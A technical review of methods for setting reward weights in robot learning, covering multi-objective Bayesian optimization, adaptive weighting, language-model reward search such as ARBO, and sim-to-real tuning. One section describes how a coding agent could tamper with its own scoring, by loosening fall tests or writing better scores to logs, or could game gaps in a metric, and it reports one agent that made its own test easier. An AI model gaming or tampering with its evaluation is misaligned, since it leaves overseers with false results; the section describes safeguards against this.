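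Setting limits can also lead to candidates that would never rank first on a weighted sum. Suppose candidate C has an error of 0.16 and uses 270 joules per metre. C scores 0.43 at the rate where A and B tie at 0.40, and either A or B beats it at every other rate. But if the error must stay below 0.17, C is the best choice, because B exceeds the limit and A uses more energy. A search on a weighted sum might discard C without anyone seeing it.

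### Keeping a set of trade-offs

Multi-objective optimization returns a set of candidates, known as the Pareto front, from which a person chooses once the results are known. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate beats it on all measures at once. A, B and C are all on it, but a policy with an error of 0.22 and an energy use of 310 is not, because A is better on both measures.

Choosing what to test next requires a measure of how much a new candidate would improve the front. One such measure is the increase in the area that the front covers. If the worst values worth considering are an error of 0.30 and an energy use of 400, A and B together cover an area of 30 in the plane of error and energy. Adding C increases this area by only 1.2, while a policy with an error of 0.12 and an energy use of 220 would add 6.4. Expected hypervolume improvement averages this gain over the surrogate's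 predictions, just as expected improvement averages the gain in a single score.

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, used this rule on a Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on a rotating arm. They tuned four controller gains directly, not reward weights. One objective was performance, measured by a quadratic cost. The other was robustness, measured by how much delay the controller could tolerate (the delay margin) or how far its commands could be weakened before the rod fell (the lower gain margin). Either margin can be measured without a model of the machine, by adding a delay or weakening the commands and checking whether the rod stays up.

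They trained five controllers of each kind in simulation, with 200 candidates per search, and ran each controller five times on the real robot in four conditions.

| Search objective | Failures, unchanged machine | With motor noise | With sensor noise | With 2 g added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Performance and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Performance and gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

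The robustness objective made a large difference even on the unchanged machine, because that machine already differed from the simulator. The choice of robustness measure mattered almost as much. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better because its estimates were less noisy.

The search was also run on the machine itself, with 70 candidates. The controller tuned for performance alone failed every time with 9 grams added, and again with 10 grams and a longer rod. The controller tuned for both objectives never failed. With 5 grams and added noise, neither failed, but the controller tuned for both had the higher cost, which contradicts the paper's claim that it was better in every condition. Each search on the machine produced only one tested controller. If each candidate had ten five-second runs to measure performance, as the paper's general description suggests,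 those runs alone took up to an hour, and the robustness tests added more.

Someone still has to choose a controller from the Pareto front. Turchetta and colleagues picked controllers near the bend of the front, where improving one objective further starts to require a large loss in the other. With only two objectives, a person can see this bend on a plot.

Optimization gets harder with more objectives. *Automatic Controller Selection on a Humanoid Robot Using Optimization Techniques* (D'Elia, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft, tuned ten parameters of the controller of Talos, a full-size humanoid. Five were weights on tasks such as placing the hands or keeping the centre of mass over the feet, and the other five set how strongly the controller corrects errors in these tasks. The search treated the tracking error on each training motion as a separate objective, rather than trading accuracy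 against energy. It used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a varied population along the Pareto front. With eight motions, a run took about two days on 256 processor cores.

Comparing candidates on eight objectives rules out few of them. If the scores on the motions were unrelated, one candidate would beat another on all eight in only 1 of 256 comparisons, compared with 1 in 4 for two objectives. The scores on real motions are related, but fronts with more than 100 candidates are still too large to test one by one on a robot. D'Elia therefore ran Bayesian optimization along the front to find settings for motions not used in the first search. In simulation, this usually found a good setting within 20 trials. It found none for a motion in which the robot touches the ground, because no setting on that front worked.

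The simulation used for the first fronts also lacked a check for collisions between parts of the robot, and many of the most accurate settings moved a hand through the hip. The lowest error for a squat was 0.02 metres without the check and 0.23 metres with it.

D'Elia then took two settings from the collision-checked search and tested them on the real robot, using motion capture to measure the errors of the hands and feet.

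| Motion | Hand-tuned, simulation | From the front, simulation | Hand-tuned, real robot | From the front, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 0.177 m | 0.166 m | 0.118 m | 0.090 m |
| Squat | 0.149 m | 0.123 m | 0.064 m | 0.139 m |

The error was 24% lower than with hand-tuned settings on the dance, but more than twice as high on the squat. D'Elia attributes the squat result partly to measurement noise and the difficulty of aligning the motion capture data, and notes that the hands shook less with the new settings. That may be right, but the same problems make the dance result less certain too. The simulated robot had fallen over with the best dance settings in a second, more accurate simulator, so the real robot used the seventh best. Switching was easy because the optimization had already produced a whole front of candidates.

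Finding a Pareto front for learned policies normally requires a separate training run for each point. *PROMO* (2026) avoids this by training one quadruped policy that takes the weights on tracking, stability and efficiency as input. The weights sum to 1, and the operator can change them after training. Other reward terms, which keep the gait viable, stay fixed, so the operator can choose only among the trade-offs those terms allow.

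### Setting the weights during training

Some researchers argue that robots don't need an outer search over weights because the learning algorithm can adjust them as it goes. Mahankali and colleagues object that a search has to train many policies, and that even the best fixed energy weight may yield a policy that sacrifices the task to save energy. They use Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which turns the weighted sum into a problem with a strict priority:

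$$\min_{\pi} F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

Here $F$ is the energy a policy uses and $J$ is its task reward. The algorithm trains two policies side by side. The first is trained only on the task, to show how much task reward is possible. The second is also trained to save energy, and the algorithm raises the weight on its task reward when it gets less task reward than the first.

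EIPO was compared with PPO under nine fixed energy weights, including zero, with three seeds each. On the task of running as fast as possible, EIPO reached 2.86 metres per second in simulation. PPO reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with one. On flat ground, EIPO also tracked commands better than PPO under any of the weights, though it used slightly more energy than the best PPO policy at low speeds.

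EIPO's lead over PPO trained on speed alone, without an energy penalty, is surprising because a perfect learner would find the fastest gait that way. The adaptive penalty must have helped the policy learn, perhaps by steering it away from poor gaits early on. A search over fixed weights could not have found this advantage, because it comes from changing the weight during training.

On a real Go1, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and a PPO policy about 1.5, but this PPO policy was already slow in simulation. Mahankali and colleagues judged the faster PPO policies, which were trained without an energy penalty, too unsafe to deploy. The hardware test confirms that EIPO's speed carries over to the robot, but doesn't compare it with the fastest alternative.

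Some manual choices remain. The starting value of the energy weight differed by a factor of 25 between tasks. The energy term includes a constant survival bonus, because the robot might otherwise end an episode early to stop losing reward. The task reward has its own weights, such as 0.5 on turning. The strict priority is also a choice, so EIPO would aim for A over B however much energy B saved.

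*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) introduces ROGER, a method that sets the reward weights by how close the robot is to its limits. ROGER divides the estimate of each penalty by its limit and squares the result. The sum of these squares, capped at 1, is the share of the total weight that goes to the penalties, and the rest goes to speed. Suppose roll and pitch are both limited to 0.2 radians. With estimates of 0.10 for roll and 0.05 for pitch, roll gets a weight of 0.25, pitch 0.06 and speed 0.69. If the roll estimate reaches 0.2, the speed weight drops to zero and the robot learns only to stay level. The estimates include a margin for random variation in the robot's movements.

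In simulation, a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 for carefully tuned fixed penalties and for CRPO, an earlier adaptive method. This is twice as fast, although the paper reports it as 50% faster. The robot exceeded a limit once in 50,000 time steps. The real robot then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached about 0.3 metres per second after 40 minutes, while dragging along a frame with slack ropes that would catch it if it fell.

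Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong concede that this safety depends on the robot and the learning rate. On a simulated one-legged hopper, ROGER increased the distance by 20% over the default reward and cut torque by 57%, but the hopper could still fall, because a small change in its movement can topple it. The experiments on the B1 used a controller with built-in rhythmic leg motion, which makes sudden failures less likely than with an ordinary neural network. A person also has to choose the limits. An angle limit of 10 degrees is easier to judge than a reward weight of 0.3, but a limit that is too strict may make the robot walk more slowly than it could.

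Both methods can save many training runs when the designer knows which quantity comes first or which limits must hold, but they need to measure each quantity during training. An outer search needs only a score after training, so it can also use results that are unavailable during simulated training, such as the battery charge left after a real walk or an operator's rating of the gait.

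## Walking robots in Isaac Lab: charging for falls, and language models as the search method

If the outer metric averages velocity error only over the steps a robot completes in its walking test, a precise gait that soon leads to a fall can score better than a less precise one that keeps the robot upright. Li and colleagues, who search over reward functions written as code, used a metric that also counts the steps missing after a fall.

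ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization) was tested on several kinds of control problem, including walking. The walking tasks run in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator that uses graphics cards, with the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot has to follow commands for its velocity and turning rate, on flat ground in one task and rough ground in another.

### The price of a fall

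An episode ends as soon as the robot falls. For every step lost this way, the metric adds the speed that the robot was told to walk at. Li and colleagues describe this charge in words. Averaged over an episode of $T$ steps, it amounts to

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t \le T_{\text{fall}}} e_t + \sum_{t > T_{\text{fall}}} v_t\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the tracking error, $v_t$ the commanded speed and $T_{\text{fall}}$ the last step before the fall. Perfect tracking scores 0. The charge makes sense because a robot that lies still has a speed of zero, so its error equals the commanded speed. A fall therefore costs as much as lying on the ground for the rest of the episode.

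The table shows four invented robots that should walk at 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Error on completed steps | Score with the fall charge |
|---|---|---|
| A: never falls | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: falls after 300 steps | 0.05 | 0.715 |
| C: falls after 980 steps | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| D: stands still | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The search would reject B, even though B does twice as well as A on the 300 steps it completes. The other 700 steps count as 1 each, so B's total is 300 × 0.05 + 700 × 1 = 715, or 0.715 per step. D gets no credit for staying upright, whereas the motionless robot does under Kim and colleagues' gait score.

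C also falls, but it beats A because it loses only 20 steps. A policy with C's error could even fall at random moments in one episode out of ten and score about 0.098, still slightly better than A. That may be acceptable in simulation, but on a real two-legged robot every fall can require a repair. Someone who wants to avoid falls even if the error becomes much larger would have to raise the penalty for falling, which again means choosing an exchange rate between falls and error.

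The penalty for falling also shrinks as the commanded speed drops. At a command of 0.05 metres per second, a robot that wobbles forward with an error of 0.08 would score better by falling at once. If the command is to stand still, a fall would carry no penalty. The same could be true of a command to turn on the spot if the penalty counts only linear speed. The metric therefore works best for tests at a brisk walk.

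The tracking metric also leaves out energy, torque, how hard the feet land and how close the robot comes to falling. The rewards that ship with Isaac Lab's walking tasks penalize torque and jerky motion, but a search on this metric can drop those penalties whenever they interfere with tracking. Yeganegi and colleagues' search removed its safety terms for the same reason. Li and colleagues plot the fall rate next to the score, which would reveal a policy that tracks well but often falls. They concede that a policy can also score well through unnatural movements, and that ARBO can't detect this because its records contain only text.

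### How the agent searches

Earlier methods that use language models to write rewards follow a fixed script. Eureka, for example, prompts the model to improve the best candidate from the last batch. Most of the search's results then go unused. In one run of a scripted tree search on a manipulation task, Li and colleagues found that 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt. Many of these were failures, which can be informative.

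ARBO instead keeps the full record and gives a language-model agent the tools to search it. For every candidate, the record holds the code, the score, a curve for each reward term over the course of training and any error message. In each round, the agent

1. reads whatever it wants from the record and from its own notes,
2. writes one or more new reward functions, with a hypothesis for each,
3. replaces its notes with its latest diagnosis, and
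4. submits the batch, after which a separate program trains and scores every candidate.

Suppose a reward for Cassie produces a policy with a score of 0.9. A Gaussian process would receive only that score and the weights. The language model also receives the value of each reward term during training. If the bonus for staying upright reached its maximum early while the term for forward speed stayed near zero, the robot is probably standing still. A search over weights could only shrink the bonus, but the language model can also change the shape of the speed term or add a term for lifting the feet.

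But the agent has no calibrated uncertainty, meaning error bars that contain the true score as often as they should. Expected improvement relies on such error bars to determine when an unfamiliar setting is worth a training run. Without them, the agent might keep refining its first success. Li and colleagues therefore set a fixed schedule. The agent proposes entirely new designs in the first five rounds, then refines the best one. After 20 refinement rounds in a row without a new best score, it returns to proposing new designs for up to five rounds. On the walking tasks, this second exploration phase may never have started. Three or more candidates per round would use up the budget of 72 within 24 rounds, and the phase could start in round 26 at the earliest.

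### Keeping the scoring code out of reach

An agent that edits files and runs commands could change how its candidates are scored, which a weight search can't do because it only outputs a list of numbers. The agent might loosen the test for a fall, shorten the episode or write a better score into the log, and the search would record an improvement. This can happen without bad intent, as when Khandelwal and Gupta's agent removed obstacles to stop the simulator freezing and so made its own test easier.

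Li and colleagues' agent can't make such changes. The task file is read-only, only the scoring program can add to the record of results, and none of the agent's tools can start that program. The last restriction also prevents the agent from testing extra candidates that don't count toward its budget. The agent's instructions also include the rule that the metric is "never yours to edit or reimplement".

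The agent is still allowed to read the code that computes the metric, and its prompt instructs it to. Reading the code helps the agent understand the goal but also reveals gaps in the metric, such as the small penalty for falling during slow commands. Separating the agent from the scoring code prevents tampering but not metric gaming, because a reward function that exploits a gap in the metric is a valid submission.

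The candidate's reward code runs inside the simulation during training, so in principle it could also alter the robot's state instead of only reading it. Testing the finished policy in a fresh copy of the simulator, without that code, would prevent such changes from affecting the test results.

### What 72 candidates cost

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other searches that use language models. All six used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the same training settings. On each walking task, every method could test 72 candidates, each trained from scratch with PPO.

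| Task | Minutes per candidate (average) | Middle 80% of candidates | Training time for 72 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D, flat ground | 72 | 48–96 | 86 hours |
| ANYmal-D, rough ground | 114 | 87–139 | 137 hours |
| Cassie, flat ground | 67 | 37–106 | 80 hours |
| Cassie, rough ground | 76 | 57–97 | 91 hours |

One method therefore needs about 395 hours of candidate training for the four tasks, and all six methods need roughly 2,400 hours if their candidates take equally long. The searches used no robot time, and they finished in less time than these totals because a machine with four graphics cards trained each batch in parallel.

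The budget counts candidates but leaves out the language model's token use. On the manipulation tasks, ARBO's agent read about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka, and wrote six times as many as Eureka. The extra tokens seem worthwhile when each candidate occupies a graphics card for an hour or more, but they would be less so with a simulator that trains a policy in a minute.

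Li and colleagues trained every candidate with the same seed. They retrained each method's best reward with five other seeds, but the scores that compare the searches come from the original seed and may partly reflect luck. They also don't report how much results vary between repeated searches, although the language model's output is random and a second search would go differently.

### An early lead that mostly disappears

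On the walking tasks, ARBO took an early lead and kept it, but the other methods had closed most of the gap by the end of the budget. Its advantage is therefore mainly speed, and it would help someone who can run 20 trainings more than someone who can run 72.

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ARBO one at a time to find out which ones matter. For walking, they did this only with Cassie on flat ground, where the seven reduced versions lost 19% of the improvement on average. Removing the record of past candidates hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes, on this task and on the three others they tested.

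The gains were larger in manipulation. On ten tasks for two simulated hands, with 128 candidates per search, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918, and Eureka came second with 0.792. The paper's headline figure of 29.9% compares ARBO with the average of its five rivals, while the lead over Eureka is 16%. More than a third of that lead comes from one task, grasping and placing an object, where ARBO's success rate was 0.984 and Eureka's was 0.527. No other rival beat Eureka on that task. Without it, ARBO averages 0.911 and Eureka 0.822.

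Li and colleagues suggest that the agent helps most when feedback is sparse. Success in manipulation is yes-or-no, so the agent has to work out from the training curves why a candidate failed, whereas tracking error shows how close a candidate came. This is plausible, but manipulation and tracking tasks also differ in many other ways.

The method also depends on the language model. With a model that doesn't reason before it answers, it gained almost nothing.

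### Does a surrogate need too many trainings?

Li and colleagues didn't test their objection that a surrogate needs too many trainings, since none of the five rivals was a Bayesian optimizer.

The best evidence on the question comes from *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In its method, URDP, a language model writes the reward terms and Bayesian optimization sets their constants, scoring each setting with a full training run. The paper compares URDP with Eureka on 35 simulated tasks and counts the training runs each needed to reach similar performance.

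| Benchmark | Eureka, average trainings | URDP, average trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (9 tasks, including walking) | 68.7 | 39.5 |
| Two-handed manipulation (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks with robot arms) | 98.7 | 32.3 |

URDP's averages are all below ARBO's budgets of 72 and 128, so a surrogate can evidently help within such a budget. The ANYmal task is the closest comparison to Li and colleagues' walkers. On a scale where an expert-written reward scores 1, URDP reached 1.2 after 47 trainings. Eureka scored 0.545 after the same number and took 91 to reach 1.11.

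This is partly because the language model gives the surrogate constants of a sensible size to start from, and a modified expected improvement discourages settings far from the best one so far. Ordinary expected improvement also worked, but URDP matched its results with 80% as many trainings.

Li and colleagues' objection is stronger when the terms keep changing. A surrogate fitted to the weights on speed and torque can't predict the score of a reward with a new term for foot height, so each new set of terms needs its own surrogate. URDP's default settings allow 16 reward functions per round and about ten trainings for each, or about 160 trainings in total. It stays far below that by discarding near-duplicates before training and by varying how long it tunes each of the others. Ten trainings are still few for one surrogate. By Stenger and colleagues' rule of thumb, the initial spread of settings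 for a reward with six weights would take all ten.

With so few trainings, it is hard to tell good tuning from luck. Yang and colleagues print the code of one reward for a running humanoid before and after tuning. Bayesian optimization changed one constant from 10 to 10.44 and the other from 0.1 to 0.36, and the score rose from 1.43 to 2.13. But these constants are inside exponentials, multiplied by the speed and by a short time step. At 6 metres per second, with a time step of one sixtieth of a second, the reward rises only from 3.73 to 3.88 per step. Such a small change is unlikely to improve the robot that much, and the tuned version was probably the luckiest of several almost identical trainings. A comparison with random constants would help show how much the surrogate contributes, but the paper's tests of URDP's parts don't include one.

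### Are language models good at setting constants?

Yang and colleagues also replaced Bayesian optimization with a language model that revised the constants itself, and the results were worse with the same number of trainings. In Eureka, where the language model chooses both the terms and the constants, rewards got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the constants. In one search, it went back and forth between the same few values.

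Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, found a similar pattern outside robotics. They tuned 14 settings of a small language model, gave each method 24 hours on one graphics card, and repeated each search three times. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Search method | Best score (average) |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 |
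| Best language-model method limited to the 14 settings | 0.9862 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| TPE, a method with a statistical model of good and bad settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Only the best of the three language-model methods limited to the 14 settings beat random search, and it did so barely. Even that method proposed settings that ran out of memory in 48% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE, although it had access to which earlier trials had failed the same way. A strong model that could rewrite the code performed about as well as TPE, while a smaller model that could also rewrite the code reached only 0.9814, so the weakness with numbers may matter less as models improve.

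These trials took five minutes each, and most searches ran more than 300 of them. A reward search with 72 candidates gives a numerical method much less data, so the method's advantage could be smaller there.

The best result came from a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. CMA-ES proposes every candidate, but on 30% of the trials the language model is given the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and may override the proposal. CMA-ES is updated with the result either way.

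Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, let the agent control the search and gave it a Gaussian process as a tool. The agent can accept the surrogate's proposal, change it or test something else, and it can narrow the allowed range or switch the acquisition function during the search. This matched good standard Bayesian optimization without prior knowledge of the problem, and did better when the agent was given hints in plain language. A similar tool could give ARBO's agent the error bars it lacks, at least while it refines a fixed set of terms.

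### Setting the constants without training a policy

The constants can also be tuned without any training runs. *R★* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to evolve the structure of a reward function, then fits the function's constants to comparisons between short pieces of robot motion. The language model writes several small programs, called critics, that pick the better of two pieces. *R★* then adjusts the constants until the preferred pieces earn more reward.

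Suppose piece A has a total speed of 10 and a total torque of 4, piece B has 8 and 1, and the critics prefer B. With a weight of 1 on speed and $w$ on torque, the rewards are

$$R_A = 10 - 4w, \qquad R_B = 8 - w$$

and a standard model of preferences gives B a probability of $1/(1+e^{R_A-R_B})$ of being preferred. With $w$ = 0.5, this is 38%, which contradicts the critics. With $w$ = 1, it is 73%. Many such comparisons together determine the weights, and none of them requires a new training run.

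The weights can only be as good as the critics, which all come from one language model and may share its mistakes. *R★* uses only pieces on which at least three of five critics agree. But if every critic has to choose A or B, at least three always agree, so the rule filters out doubtful cases only if the critics can also declare a tie.

Evidence on how well this works is mixed. Li, Hao and colleagues report better results with R★ than with Eureka on eight manipulation tasks. In the comparison with ARBO, however, R★ averaged 0.640 on the two-handed tasks, compared with 0.792 for Eureka. That comparison used a reimplementation of R★ because no official code was available, and the reimplementation may lack important details.

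Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, kept Bayesian optimization but gave it a score that takes little computation. Their method, FLORA, learns a reward for a robot arm from five recorded demonstrations. A language model writes a function that estimates progress on a task, such as opening a box, and Bayesian optimization sets the function's thresholds and weights using the upper confidence bound. The score is high if the estimated progress rises steadily during a demonstration and the function recognizes each stage of the task. Computing the score only requires running the function on the recordings, so the number of evaluations hardly limits the search.

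The robot then earns reward for increases in estimated progress and loses it for decreases, so moving back and forth near the goal earns no net reward.

This score can be gamed too, because all five demonstrations succeed. A function that rises with time can score well even if it can't recognize a failure. Xu and colleagues saw this with a neural network trained for the same score in place of the written function. The network's estimates followed the course of successful runs slightly better than the written function's (a correlation of 0.99 versus 0.97), but its ranking of successful, partly successful and random runs matched the correct order less well (a correlation of 0.60 versus 0.80).

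A real Franka arm trained for 20 minutes with the written functions opened a box and inserted a peg in 20 of 20 attempts each. The best rival reward led to 8 successes with the box and 5 with the peg. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder, with 9 successes in 20 attempts after an hour of training and none for the rivals. The approach doesn't carry over directly to ANYmal-D or Cassie, because a robot that follows velocity commands has no finished state to make progress towards.

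## Scoring retrained policies on the real robot

The searches that retrained a neural policy for every set of reward weights scored those policies in simulation. Searches that scored candidates on a real robot, such as the one on Apollo, didn't have to train a policy for each candidate. A study could combine the two approaches by training a policy in simulation for each set of weights and then scoring every policy in robot trials. A literature search of research preprints found no study that does this. The hardware review by Stenger and colleagues doesn't mention one, although its list of tuned controllers ranges from simple feedback gains to neural networks. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

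Scoring retrained policies on the real robot would be useful because the best weights can differ between simulation and hardware. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) note in *AMOR* that smoothness terms typically need much larger weights on a real robot. A search that scores policies only in simulation can't find these larger weights unless the simulator includes whatever makes jerky motion harmful.

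### BayRn: the same loop with simulator settings

The nearest experiment varies the simulator instead of the reward. Policies often work better on a robot if they train in many slightly different simulated worlds, a technique called domain randomization. Somebody has to decide how much the masses, friction and other properties should vary. In a method called BayRn, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, leave this decision to an outer loop:

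$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} F_{\text{real}}(A(\phi))$$

Here $\phi$ holds the mean and variance of each randomized property, $A(\phi)$ is the policy trained in simulations with properties drawn from those distributions, and $F_{\text{real}}$ is that policy's average score on the robot. Replacing $\phi$ with the reward weights $w$ would give the missing experiment.

BayRn starts with five random settings. For each one, it trains a policy in simulation and runs it five times on the robot. It then fits a Gaussian process to the average scores, picks the next setting by expected improvement, and trains and tests again. The search ends after 15 more settings, or earlier if a policy passes a success threshold, so it needs at most 20 × 5 = 100 robot trials. Finally, BayRn trains a policy using the setting with the highest predicted score.

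Muratore and colleagues tested BayRn on two machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, which had to swing its rod up and balance it. The search chose eight numbers, each trial lasted 6 seconds, and the machine reset itself. The second was a Barrett WAM arm, which had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The search chose ten numbers and each trial lasted 3.5 seconds, but a person had to steady the ball beforehand and enter the score afterwards: 1 for a catch, 0.5 for hitting the rim and 0 otherwise. A policy that always hit the rim would score the same as one that caught the ball half the time and otherwise missed completely.

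The comparison covered 20 policies per method, with five robot trials per policy. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the robots. On the pendulum, the median policy succeeded with both BayRn and a fixed, broad randomization, but the fixed randomization was much less consistent. Most of the benefit on the pendulum therefore came from randomizing at all, and BayRn's search mainly made success more reliable. On the ball task, BayRn did better than the fixed randomization.

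BayRn can use much the same score in training and on the robot, but a search over reward weights would need a separate outer metric because the training reward changes with the weights. Bad scores would also be hard to interpret. Muratore and colleagues point out that their surrogate can't distinguish a failed training run from a good policy that doesn't transfer to the robot, and they suggest retraining when the simulated reward is too low. A search over reward weights could check the outer metric in simulation instead, which would also avoid running policies on the robot that can't walk in simulation.

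*AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared a BayRn-style search with learning directly from robot trials, using an arm that pushes a bottle towards a target. A perfect score is 1.

| Robot trials | BayRn-style search | Learning directly on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The search did worse than direct learning at every budget, and it needed 24 trials to get started. But the policy only had to choose an angle and a speed for one push, so there was little to learn. On a harder task, scooping up food with a spatula, direct learning did badly. For a walking robot, learning everything on hardware would probably take far more trials.

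### Comparing movements instead of scores

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, decided against a full search over simulator settings because it would have required a lot of training and, more critically, too many robot trials.

The SimOpt method trains a policy and runs it three times on the robot. It then runs the same policy in thousands of simulations with different settings and shifts the settings towards those that best reproduce the robot's recorded movements. Each shift is small, because the policy has trained only near the old settings. The method then retrains the policy under the new settings.

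In one task, an ABB Yumi arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. Each round of training took about 7 minutes on a cluster of 64 graphics cards. After two updates, based on six robot trials, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. In the other task, a Franka Panda arm opened a drawer in 20 of 20 attempts after a single update based on three trials. (A policy that fails 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row.)

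SimOpt needs few robot trials because each one supplies a whole recorded movement instead of a single score. This doesn't solve how to choose reward weights, since a simulator can predict a good gait and a bad one equally well. It could help indirectly, by using a few robot trials to make the simulator more accurate before a search over weights begins there. However, Muratore and colleagues found that SimOpt sometimes chose extreme simulator settings, which led to a useless policy, then uninformative robot data, and then even worse settings.

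### Testing on the robot only after the search

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes DrEureka (2024) among systems in which language models write rewards. DrEureka's language model also chooses the ranges for domain randomization. The resulting policies run on the robot only once the reward is final, so the trials can show whether a policy works, but the search doesn't use them to improve the reward.

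*Text2Touch* (2025) follows a similar order for a robot hand that handles objects by touch. Full training takes 8 billion simulated steps, too many to repeat for every reward, so the search trains a policy on each candidate reward for only 150 million steps. Work on the real robot begins after this search.

This order uses the least robot time, but it can miss weights that work better on hardware than in simulation. A compromise would be to test the best five or ten policies from the simulated search on the robot and include some with unusually large smoothness weights.

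### Avoiding a full retraining

Huang, Sontakke and colleagues (2023) shorten BayRn's training in *BayRnTune* by continuing from an earlier policy. On three benchmark tasks, each new setting took 200,000 training steps instead of 1 million. They tested this only in simulation, where continuing from the most recent policy usually worked best. If this method were used to tune reward weights, however, a candidate's score would also depend on the weights used to train earlier policies, so training from scratch with the winning weights might produce a different gait.

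Like PROMO, AMOR trains a single policy that takes reward weights as input, so changing the weights of its seven reward terms requires no retraining. Alegre and colleagues then tuned the weights by hand to make difficult motions work on a physical robot. Bayesian optimization could do this tuning instead, and each candidate would need only robot time. However, one network has to learn every trade-off, and it might handle each less well than a specialized policy.

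Another approach is to calculate how a small change in the weights would affect the trained policy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, derive such a formula for both simulator settings and reward parameters. In a minimal example, a policy consists of just a walking speed $v$, and its training reward is $wv - v^2/2$. Training stops where the slope with respect to $v$ is zero:

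$$w - v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dv}{dw} = 1$$

If robot trials show that walking slightly faster would improve the outer metric, the weight should go up. For a neural network, the same calculation involves a very large matrix and is valid only near a policy that has finished training. Anand and colleagues demonstrate the method on simple simulated examples.

### What 50 candidates would cost

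Without such shortcuts, the robot time for a search is roughly

$$\text{candidates} \times \text{trials per candidate} \times (\text{run time} + \text{reset time}) + \text{repairs}$$

Suppose a search tests 50 candidates with ten trials each, and each trial takes two minutes including the reset. The trials take about 17 hours in total. If one trial in five ends in a fall, the robot falls 100 times. If one fall in 50 breaks something that takes four hours to fix, repairs add another eight hours.

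If each policy trains for 70 minutes, about as long as the flat-ground walkers in Isaac Lab, each candidate takes 90 minutes and the whole search takes 75 hours. The robot is idle for more than three quarters of that time, and somebody has to come back for 50 separate test sessions. Training five candidates in parallel would reduce the total to about 28 hours and the number of sessions to ten, but the search would have to choose each candidate without knowing the scores of the other four in its batch.

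Zwane, Cheney and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Dynamic Tasks on a Large-scale Soft Robot* that setting up, monitoring and resetting their 1.3-metre inflatable arm takes hours of human time per evaluation. If each evaluation took three hours, 50 candidates would take 150 hours.

Automatic resets can remove most of this work. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents first used human feedback to build programs that reset each task and checked for success. They then improved the training code and controllers of two-armed robots through real trials. With one robot, the agents took about five hours to master pushing a T-shaped block into place. With eight robots, they took two hours but used 16 robot-hours instead of five. The robots also spent a smaller share of the time moving, because the agents were reading about each other's results.

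*SimEX* (2026), by contrast, uses very little robot time. Its agent tests many possible repairs in simulation after each real run. With 10 minutes on the robot per task, it succeeded in 26 of 30 final trials, while the strongest competing method succeeded in 3. However, the agent improved control programs, not reward weights.

| Search | Robot or human time |
|---|---|
| Example with 50 candidates | 500 trials, 17 hours plus repairs |
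| BayRn, pendulum | At most 100 trials, 10 minutes of motion |
| BayRn, ball and cup | At most 100 trials, 6 minutes of motion plus manual resets |
| Chebotar and colleagues, peg | 6 trials before the final test |
| Ren and colleagues, BayRn-style search | 24 to 48 trials |
| *SimEX* | 10 minutes per task |
| *ENPIRE*, block pushing with one robot | About 5 hours, including time when the robot is idle |
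| Zwane and colleagues | Hours of human time per evaluation |

### Why fall rates need so many trials

Ten trials per candidate may sound thorough, but they say little about how often a robot falls. If the true fall rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate after $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With ten trials and a true fall rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. A robot that falls in 20% of trials has an 11% chance of completing all ten without a fall. If all 50 candidates were that unreliable, about five would finish their ten trials without falling.

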